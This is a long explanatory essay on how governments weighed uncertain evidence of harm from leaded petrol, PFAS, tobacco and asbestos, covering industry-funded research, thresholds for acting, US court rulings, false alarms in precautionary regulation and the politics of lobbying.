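For his best-known study, published in 1979, Herbert Needleman used public research money to collect milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and measure the lead in the teeth, which reflects years of exposure. He reported that children with high lead levels scored about four to five points lower on IQ tests than children with low levels. Industry representatives called the difference small.

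A five-point drop in average IQ is large for a population, even though the loss in each child is too small for a parent or doctor to tell which children were affected. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If the average falls to 95 and the spread stays the same, 4.8 per cent score below 70 and only 1.0 per cent above 130.

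Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by about 50 per cent and average blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The decline allowed researchers to detect subtler harm. Bridbord and Hanson note that before the phase-out virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood, so nobody could have studied the effects of lower levels. Health officials had set the level of concern at 60 micrograms in the 1960s, but later research found damage at around 5.

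The EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986, and a ban on the remaining sales for road vehicles took effect in 1996. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) describes how New Zealand's energy ministry argued in 1983 that the government should not act without local evidence from a national survey of blood lead. The additive supplier Associated Octel supported that position. New Zealand ended sales in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference.

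### PFAS and unpublished results

For decades there was hardly any scientific debate about PFAS, so their makers had no need to dominate it. The two compounds with the longest record are PFOA, which the companies called C8, and PFOS. 3M made PFOA and sold it to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon.

In *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff compared what the two companies knew with what outsiders could read. They checked all 39 documents in a collection at the University of California, San Francisco, for six ways in which companies influence science, identified by earlier research on tobacco, drugs and other industries. The documents date from 1961 to 2006, and the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained them by suing DuPont. Gaber and colleagues found evidence of four of the six: the companies had steered research questions, suppressed unfavourable results, misled the public and employees,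 and set their own safety standards. The documents did not show the companies paying for favourable studies or taking such studies directly to officials.

To establish the public record, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers. The search returned 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980. The table combines their findings with the chronology in *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018).

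| Year | What company research found | When outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Low doses of Teflon-related chemicals enlarged rats' livers | 1980s, from published animal studies of PFAS |
| 1978 | PFOA damaged the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys | 2000, when the EPA received the full report |
| 1981 | PFAS were present in the umbilical cord blood of a worker's baby | About 2001 |
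| 1993 | PFOS passed into the milk of goats | 2004, from a study of human milk |

Some company researchers noticed problems and then stopped pursuing them. In 1978 DuPont's occupational physician found raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, nearly four times as often in workers near Teflon production as in a comparison group. The company sent samples to two laboratories. Their results followed the same pattern, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

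DuPont surveyed pregnant workers and found that two of eight babies born to employees exposed to C-8 had eye defects. About 3 per cent of American babies have a major birth defect of any kind, so two or more among eight would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Eye defects alone are much rarer. The numbers were too small to prove a cause, but 3M had also seen eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical. It then told its staff in April 1981, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont," and did not publish the survey.

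Since the late 1970s, US law has required companies to report to the EPA any evidence that their chemicals pose a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.45 million to settle charges that it had failed to do so. Its annual revenue from PFOA products was about $1 billion.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew of the danger by 1970, forty years before the public health community. That comparison favors their argument too much, because the 1970 document described toxicity in general terms, from laboratory tests, while the public evidence of around 2011 concerned cancer and other diseases in people. They also give a lead of at least 21 years, which is easier to defend because it compares more similar evidence.

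The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1980 3M's medical director published a finding that the compounds persisted in workers' blood, and a review the same year briefly mentioned the monkey studies. By the late 1980s outside researchers had written that PFOA might pose a "severe health risk". If the first credible warning were dated from those papers instead of the 1998 notice to the EPA, the delay in the American response would be well over a decade, not four years. But few scientists pursued the subject. Until at least 1990 they could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical through the body.

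Official assessments could omit evidence for years after it was disclosed. Grandjean found that neither the EPA nor the European Food Safety Authority cited the monkey study of immune damage in its 2009 assessment of PFAS, although the study had been public for nine years. The EPA called the human evidence inconclusive. A 1992 thesis had already reported lower white blood cell counts in workers with more PFOA in their blood, but no journal article followed. Grandjean argues that regulators treated missing evidence as evidence of safety.

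Later studies supported the early signs. In 2012 Grandjean and his colleagues reported that children with twice the exposure to PFOA and PFOS had antibody levels up to 50 per cent lower after routine vaccinations. The next year they used the data to estimate a benchmark dose, the exposure that produces a chosen amount of harm. Their result implied a limit below 1 nanogram per litre of drinking water. Regulators at first disregarded this estimate because the study had no unexposed comparison group, which nobody could have found. Grandjean is not a neutral judge of this dispute, since he conducted the research and gave expert evidence against 3M. A Danish study found no link between PFAS in mothers' blood and children's hospital stays for infection, although its measurements have been questioned.

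Official limits are now much closer to his figure. The EPA's advisory level for PFOA in drinking water was 400 nanograms per litre in 2009 and 70 in 2016. In April 2024 the agency set binding limits of 4 each for PFOA and PFOS. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep those limits but give water suppliers until 2031 to comply, two years longer than planned. It also said it would withdraw and reconsider its limits on several other PFAS.

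The European Union's drinking-water limits on PFAS have applied since January 2026. Member states can cap the combined concentration of 20 PFAS at 100 nanograms per litre, or the total of all PFAS at 500. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting the whole family of chemicals, and the EU's chemicals agency planned to complete its evaluation by the end of 2026.

### Cigarettes and research that kept the question open

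Cigarette makers could not withhold the central evidence, because they had not produced it. In their 1950 study, Doll and Hill questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 similar patients with other illnesses. This is a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and looks back for differences in their past. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients:

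(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, and it was far too high for a small bias to explain. Wynder and Graham's American study also linked smoking to lung cancer. Among 605 men with the disease, 96.5 per cent had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 per cent of other male hospital patients. In late 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had caused cancer in 44 per cent of them.

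The heads of most large American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the companies believed their products were "not injurious to health". The companies also promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

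The committee's scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once led the main American cancer charity. The committee gave grants to university scientists, often to study how cancer develops in general, including the roles of heredity and viruses. Much of this was ordinary science, but it helped the companies because continuing research made the cause of lung cancer seem still unknown and supplied credible experts who could discuss other causes.

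Many of the people involved privately believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met who discussed the subject held this view.

The most sophisticated objection came from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that some inherited trait might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to develop cancer. Fisher was a consultant to the British tobacco industry, but his argument deserved an answer on its merits. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues supplied one in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a hidden trait is present in a share p1 of smokers and a smaller share p0 of non-smokers. If the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by k, then:

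Apparent relative risk of smoking = [1 + p1(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p0(k − 1)]

If some trait other than smoking explained why smokers got more lung cancer, their relative risk could not exceed the trait's prevalence among smokers divided by its prevalence among non-smokers, however strongly the trait raised the risk. To explain a relative risk of nine, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. It would also have needed to explain why the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit.

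Surgeon General Luther Terry let the industry object to any proposed member of his 1964 committee on smoking and excluded anyone who had already taken a public position, which left the companies little room to complain of bias. The ten members reviewed thousands of papers and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that average smokers had about nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a large American cigarette maker, had written privately that nicotine was addictive, but the company chose not to give the committee its parent group's research on the subject.

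After 1964 the companies were no longer trying to persuade scientists. A 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal accepted that most of the public already thought cigarettes were harmful in some way. It stated that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in people's minds. The proposal concerned public relations, so it cannot show the purpose of every industry grant, but it explains why an inconclusive study was worth paying for. The research committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, continued until the late 1990s.

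### The measured effect of funding

Internal documents can show what particular companies intended, but not how often funding is associated with a favourable answer. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured this in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and identified which authors had links to the tobacco industry. Assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it.

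| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known link | 75 | 10 (13%) |

After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a review concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88.4 times as high when its authors had industry links. The 95 per cent confidence interval was very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two industry-linked reviews had found passive smoking harmful. An odds ratio also sounds larger than the underlying difference in percentages. Industry-linked authors were seven times as likely as other authors to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

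The study does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Either process makes reassuring reviews more common in the literature regulators read, so the distinction matters less to them than it might seem.

The association is weaker in medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

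The evidence from other fields is less certain. Nicholas Chartres, Alice Fabbri and Lisa Bero reviewed nutrition research in 2016 and found a similar ratio for conclusions, 1.31, but the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.72, so chance could explain the result.

### Sound company research and honest uncertainty

Companies also pay for good research. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored drug studies were no worse than other drug studies on most standard measures of quality, and were better at blinding, which means hiding from participants which treatment they receive. Merck's own trials showed that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. A 1991 survey by Michael Cummings and colleagues found that the great majority of scientists funded by the Council for Tobacco Research believed that smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases.

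The PFAS documents also show that DuPont's toxicologists correctly identified the liver as a sensitive target in 1961 and recommended handling the chemicals "with extreme care". The damage came from DuPont's decision not to publish. Rejecting all company-funded research would therefore discard some of the best evidence of harm. Regulators would gain more if they could see every study a company has run, including those it abandoned, and if others could repeat them.

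Some of the uncertainty was real, too. In 1925 nobody had measured how exhaust affected the public. As late as the early 1970s, many public health scientists thought old paint was the main source of lead poisoning in children, and feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would divert money from the paint problem. The US health department opposed the EPA's rule, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Bridbord and Hanson attribute part of this opposition to rivalry between agencies, but concede that the evidence on low-level exposure was not yet well established.

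A company's later actions make it easier to judge whether its doubts were honest. The 1926 committee proposed long-term public research, but Kehoe persuaded the government to leave that work to the industry. DuPont saw a possible pattern of birth defects but told its workers that it knew of no evidence.

The EPA, by contrast, sought outside review when it was uncertain. Its first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula that linked lead in air to lead in blood. The agency then published seven questions about the health evidence and invited answers from scientists and other departments. Independent scientists and the industry criticised the formula, and the EPA dropped it. Respondents also pointed the agency to newer research on contaminated dirt and dust, which became the basis for the final rule, issued less than two years after the first proposal.

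## How much proof regulators had to produce before acting

The EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol while scientists were still arguing about how much harm the exhaust did. It also spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which everyone agreed could kill, and lost in court. The evidence against asbestos was stronger, but the EPA issued that ban under a law on industrial chemicals that required much more proof.

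### A threshold for acting on uncertain evidence

A regulator with incomplete evidence can make two mistakes. Restricting a harmless product has a cost, C, such as higher prices and the loss of whatever the product did well. Leaving a harmful product on sale has a cost, H, which consists mostly of illness and death and which the regulator must somehow put on the same scale as C. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, then:

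Expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × C

Expected cost of waiting = p × H

Restricting is the better choice when waiting has the higher expected cost, which is true when:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless product and H the harm from failing to restrict a dangerous one. If C is 1 and H is 9, the regulator should act once the probability of danger passes 10 per cent, which means restricting some products that are probably harmless. If C and H are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. H is harder to estimate in practice. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. An official who counts only what is easy to measure will therefore underestimate H and set the threshold too high.

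Scientists use a different rule. By convention, they call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Meeting this "95 per cent confidence" standard does not mean the product is 95 per cent likely to be harmful, and the standard does not account for how bad it would be to restrict a safe product or to delay restricting a harmful one. A regulator who waited until harm was 95 per cent probable would be treating the first mistake as 19 times as bad as the second.

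The imaginary product that caused 1,050 cases of a common disease instead of 1,000 shows the difference. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about 6 per cent of the time, so the study would narrowly fail the scientists' test. Suppose experts had previously seen a 10 per cent chance that the product raised the risk by a twentieth. A count of 1,050 is about 3.4 times as likely if they were right to worry as it is if the product is harmless. The probability of harm is now:

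(0.1 × 3.4) ÷ (0.1 × 3.4 + 0.9) ≈ 27 per cent

A regulator with a threshold of 10 per cent should act on this study, even though a journal would report no significant effect. The calculation assumes that the study was free of bias, which is a large assumption when the relative risk is only 1.05.

Agencies can also require more proof through technical choices that outsiders rarely notice. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely…*, describe how the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority assessed animal studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. Toxicologists can compare each dosed group with undosed animals or test for a rising trend across the doses. The EPA's guidelines accept a statistically significant result from either test, but both agencies discounted trends when the group comparisons were not significant.

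If two independent tests each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, requiring both to be positive would reduce the chance to 36 per cent. Accepting either would raise it to 84 per cent, but would also nearly double the false alarm rate, from 5 to about 10 per cent. The actual differences would be smaller because both tests use the same animals. Chartres's co-authors Vincent Cogliano and Kurt Straif had each run the assessment programme of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, so they were not neutral in this dispute.

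The threshold for acting is lower when a government can reverse a restriction but the harm is permanent. Suppose a mistaken ban would cost $100 million a year for 20 years, or $2 billion in all, and a mistaken delay would cost $1.8 billion. A ban is then justified if the probability that the product is harmful exceeds 53 per cent. If the government would discover its error and lift the ban after two years, the mistaken ban would cost only $200 million and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

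A government that waits can still act later, so H should include only the harm from exposure during the wait. That harm may be small if it appears quickly and good evidence is a year away. It was large for asbestos, which causes disease decades after exposure.

### Lead, benzene and "significant risk"

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, came close to requiring the EPA to prove actual harm before it could control a fuel additive. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm, while the EPA took it to mean a significant risk of harm. A three-judge panel rejected the EPA's rule by two votes to one in December 1974, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to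 four.

The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. The judges also refused to tie danger to a fixed probability. The public could be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or from a greater risk of a lesser harm, so the risk needed to justify regulation was inversely proportional to the harm. The threshold formula gives almost the same answer as this rule when H is much larger than C, because C ÷ (C + H) is then close to C ÷ H. The judges did not include C in their definition of danger, although the act separately required the EPA to consider other feasible ways of controlling emissions.

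The manufacturers also wanted the EPA to show what lead from petrol did by itself. That was practically impossible, because an average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms of lead a day from food, and some children also swallowed old paint. The judges said lead from every source has the same effect once it reaches the blood, and let the EPA consider the total. If they had ruled the other way, the makers of any product that added to an existing pollutant could have blamed the other sources.

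The majority relied partly on a 1975 case about the Reserve Mining Company, which was discharging asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. Another appeals court had ordered the company to stop, even though the theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was "acceptable but unproved". It gave the company a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote.

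The Supreme Court was stricter in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The case was about benzene, a petrol ingredient and industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that nobody had shown any exposure to a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the rule five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers at significant risk.

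Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer clearly would not count as significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. The phrase "significant risk" had helped the EPA in the lead case because the manufacturers were demanding proof of actual harm, but it hurt OSHA because the agency had not estimated the size of the risk. OSHA did the additional work and issued the same limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

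### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was harder to satisfy than either of these standards. Wilson and Schwarzman (2009), in *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, explain that about 62,000 chemicals were already in commercial use when Congress passed the act, and their makers could go on selling them without producing new evidence. Before the EPA could order tests on one of these chemicals, it needed evidence that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment were exposed to large amounts of it. The agency reviewed about 1,200 of the chemicals in 15 years, although it considered about 16,000 to be of possible concern.

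Restricting a chemical was harder still. The EPA needed substantial evidence that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that the rule's benefits outweighed its costs, including the lost value of the product. It also had to show that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy and that no other law could deal with the problem.

Wilson and Schwarzman found that by 2009 the EPA had used this power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals out of 62,000, and each only partly: PCBs, CFCs, dioxins, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Congress had specifically required the PCB rule, and a court overturned most of the asbestos rule. This count somewhat exaggerates the lack of control, because air, water and workplace laws covered about 1,100 substances. But those laws mainly limited emissions and exposure, and did not give the EPA the same power to review products before sale.

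### Asbestos from the first warnings to the 2024 rule

Doctors and inspectors had been warning about asbestos for about 80 years before the EPA began work on a ban. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp dust was injuring workers. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover people who worked with it, according to Järvholm and Burdorf. In 1930 the British government inspectors E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they studied had asbestosis, a disabling scarring of the lungs. Their work led to the British dust rules of 1931.

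Evidence that asbestos caused cancer followed more slowly. Doctors described individual cases from the 1930s onward. Richard Doll established the link with lung cancer among factory workers in the 1950s, and Irving Selikoff and his colleagues confirmed it among American insulators in the 1960s. They found that asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by a similar amount in smokers and non-smokers. Yet employers and officials often told exposed workers to stop smoking before telling them about the asbestos.

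Even when British regulators set a numerical limit for asbestos, they based it on asbestosis, which was easier to measure than cancer. Officials estimated that 1 per cent of workers would develop asbestosis after a total exposure of 100 "fibre-years" (fibres per cubic centimetre of air multiplied by years of work). Over a 50-year career, that exposure averages 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, which Britain adopted as its limit in 1969 and several other countries copied. Critics pointed out at the time that the limit would not prevent cancer. The European Union has since decided on a limit of 0.01, 200 times lower.

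The EPA announced in 1979 that it might use the Toxic Substances Control Act against asbestos. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that every type of asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1986 it formally found an unreasonable risk and proposed several options, from labels to a ban. It took two more years of comments and hearings, then ordered a three-stage ban on most asbestos products in July 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

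Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic but objected mainly that the EPA had compared a total ban only with no further action. Because the Toxic Substances Control Act required the least burdensome adequate remedy, the agency should have started with the mildest option and calculated the costs and benefits of each step until it reached one that reduced the risk enough. The EPA had not done this because it believed no level of exposure was safe, but the judges said Congress had not asked it to eliminate all risk.

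The Fifth Circuit also criticised the EPA's arithmetic. The EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000. On its figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each. The agency argued that lives saved after 2000 justified the expense, but it had treated them as "unquantified benefits" and not estimated how many there would be. Because asbestos diseases take several decades to develop, a 13-year calculation was a poor way to assess the hazard and made the EPA's case look weaker than it was.

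Another of the judges' corrections would have worked against victims of slow diseases. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, which means giving them less weight the later they come. The EPA discounted lives from the date of exposure, but the judges wanted it to use the date of injury. At an illustrative rate of 3 per cent a year, preventing a death 35 years from now counts as only 0.36 of preventing one today:

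1 ÷ 1.03³⁵ ≈ 0.36

Changing the date could therefore remove nearly two-thirds of the benefit of preventing a mesothelioma. A longer period of analysis would have increased the benefits, so the combined effect of the judges' corrections is unclear.

Some of the criticism was sound. The EPA had refused to assess the risks of likely substitutes, although some were known carcinogens, and had disclosed an important method for estimating exposure only after the hearings closed. But the asbestos ban might have survived these faults under the Clean Air Act, which required only a rational basis for the lead rule. The ban instead needed "substantial evidence", a more demanding test. The comparison is imperfect, because different judges heard the cases and the lead rule reduced lead gradually rather than banning it.

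The Fifth Circuit still allowed the EPA to ban products that manufacturers had already stopped making (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). American asbestos use continued to fall anyway, from 217,000 tons in 1983 to 32,000 in 1993, as workplace rules tightened and lawsuits made the material expensive to sell. The ruling probably mattered more for other chemicals. After 1991, the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act, which came to be seen as a dead letter (Rothschild, 2024).

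In June 2016, Congress amended the act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, make the EPA judge whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. The EPA included asbestos in the first ten chemicals it reviewed. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type companies still imported. Most uses had to end within two years, but some chlorine plants had up to 12 years to convert.

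Industry groups and an organisation for asbestos victims challenged the rule from opposite sides, and the cases went to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan in July. The rule was still in force then, and the litigation continued. Even if the rule survives, it covers only one type of asbestos and does not require anyone to remove asbestos already in buildings.

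### What drug approval catches and misses

For medicines, American law puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the old chemicals law, a chemical could usually stay on the market without such studies. Companies had to notify the EPA before selling a new chemical, but they had to supply only the safety data they already had. Wilson and Schwarzman report that 85 per cent of the notices contained no data on health effects. Companies faced no penalty for skipping tests, and testing risked turning up something they would have to disclose.

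Trials done before a drug is approved can miss some of its dangers. By the rule of thumb that applied to Dow's vinyl chloride workers, a trial of 3,000 patients that finds no case of a side effect cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer that side effect. A trial lasting a few months also cannot detect a cancer that takes 20 years to appear. Rofecoxib's effect on heart attacks became clear only in trials reported after the drug went on sale.

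Requiring proof of safety also does harm when it delays a useful product. If a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year and turns out to be safe, each additional year of testing means 1,000 deaths it would have prevented. The case for requiring proof before approval is weaker when a product has large benefits and no good alternative, and stronger when a maker only wants to replace one floor tile with another.

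In 2006, the European Union adopted a chemicals law, REACH, that falls between the two American systems. It requires companies to provide safety information on about 30,000 chemicals, including those already on sale, and to get permission for certain uses of the most worrying ones. While the law was being developed, the European Commission predicted that it would save €50 billion in occupational disease costs over 30 years.

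### How common false alarms are

A low threshold produces more false alarms, and critics of precaution argue that governments already restrict many harmless products. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find claims of this kind. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list of 88 claimed false alarms divides as follows:

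| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms had little in common. One began in 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected 12 American soldiers and killed one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Because the disease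 was rare, doctors noticed the increase quickly, and officials suspended the programme that December. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread, which would have kept most of the protection with much less risk.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not apply to people. The US government also withheld new approvals for irradiating food from the late 1960s until the 1980s, although the treatment kills bacteria and proved safe for consumers. In 1971 officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they wrongly expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again.

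Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports this less strongly than they suggest. They started with cases chosen by critics rather than a random sample of regulations, so the count cannot show what share of restrictions are mistaken. Two of the four false alarms they found were not restrictions on a product. Those four are about 5 per cent of the 88 cases, but the figure would rise to 41 per cent if all 32 uncertain cases proved to be false alarms. Some of the 32 will surely prove to be real hazards. They include health problems from Teflon, and the EPA has since set drinking-water limits for PFOA, a chemical long used to make it.

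The classification is also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that they had called some risks "real" without evidence of actual harm and had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Their definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because proving something harmless can take as long as proving it dangerous.

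### California's furniture rule

California's furniture flammability rule shows how a precaution can create a diffuse hazard. From 1975 the state required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers usually complied by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Few of them wanted to make separate sofas for California, so they sold treated furniture across the country, and the chemicals escaped from the foam into household dust. Researchers later linked some of these chemicals to cancer in animals and to poorer development in children.

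House fires were a real danger, so this was not a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's sense. But California required a test that encouraged manufacturers to use flame retardants, without checking whether the chemicals were safe. The test also did little to stop fires, because a sofa's fabric usually catches fire before the foam does, and the burning fabric produces flames too large for the treated foam to resist. In 2013, after 38 years, California replaced it with a test of whether the fabric resists smouldering, which manufacturers could pass without flame retardants.

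In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) cite the furniture rule to argue against early laws on AI. They believe that lawmakers are much more likely to act too soon than too late, because a statute creates businesses and habits that keep it in place after its purpose has gone. One example cannot establish that, and the long delays over lead and asbestos are evidence against it. But they are right that restrictions can be hard to reverse. Congress did not remove the saccharin warning until 2000, 23 years after it began. Dickinson and Frazier suggest giving laws an expiry date, so that legislators must find evidence to renew them. A mistaken restriction would then do less harm, so a regulator should need less proof before acting.

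## Organised producers, scattered victims and available substitutes

In the Toxic Substances Control Act, Congress set a demanding standard of proof for chemicals and excluded tobacco. Manufacturers have a much stronger incentive than the public to influence how much evidence lawmakers require and which products they allow an agency to regulate. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

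### The arithmetic of lobbying

Suppose a policy costs 200 million people $5 a year each and brings five firms $200 million a year each. Both sides have $1 billion a year at stake. Suppose also that every $1 million spent on lobbying raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. A firm that spends $1 million can expect to gain $2 million in the first year, which is 1 per cent of $200 million, so lobbying pays even if the other four firms contribute nothing. For a citizen who gives $10 to the opposing campaign, the expected gain is:

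$5 × 0.01 × (10 ÷ 1,000,000) = $0.0000005

The same $10 is worth $100 to the public as a whole, but almost all of that benefit goes to other people, who receive it whether or not they contributed. Even if each person lost $50 under the policy, so that the public lost ten times what the firms gained, the citizen's return on $10 would still be a tiny fraction of a cent.

A diffuse hazard can easily produce stakes of this size. If a product gives each of 200 million people a one-in-two-million chance of death every year, it kills about 100 of them a year. At $10 million per death, the annual harm is $5 a person.

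Olson concluded that small groups organise far more easily than large ones. Large groups usually need to compel membership, as some trade unions do, or offer members something that outsiders cannot get. His theory understates how often people act on principle. Millions pay to join environmental groups, which have influenced American decisions on pesticides. Olson's theory is better at explaining why the public is usually the weaker side than why it sometimes wins.

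In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on almost everyone.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight or bargain | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win, with little publicity |
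| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the few can usually block action | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on general opinion |

Restricting a diffuse hazard normally falls under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He thought such a law could pass if somebody took up the cause of unorganised people, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. This "policy entrepreneur" has to use a scandal or crisis to get attention, connect the law to a popular value such as health, and put its opponents on the defensive. Public attention then fades while the industry stays interested, so the industry may win back in later rules and amendments what it lost in the original vote.

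### Cigarettes, a mild warning and four exemptions

After the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, held a three-day hearing on cigarette warnings. Time magazine described an $8 billion industry with 70 million customers. The FTC wanted packets to carry a warning that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The FTC ordered warnings on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July.

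The companies won a postponement and then took the matter to Congress, as the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy recounts. The law passed in 1965 required packets to state only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". CDC's *Legislation* records that the law also prohibited any other health warning on packets and, for three years, any warning in advertisements. This was pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels, or the courts, from imposing their own requirements, and it restricted the FTC as well as the states.

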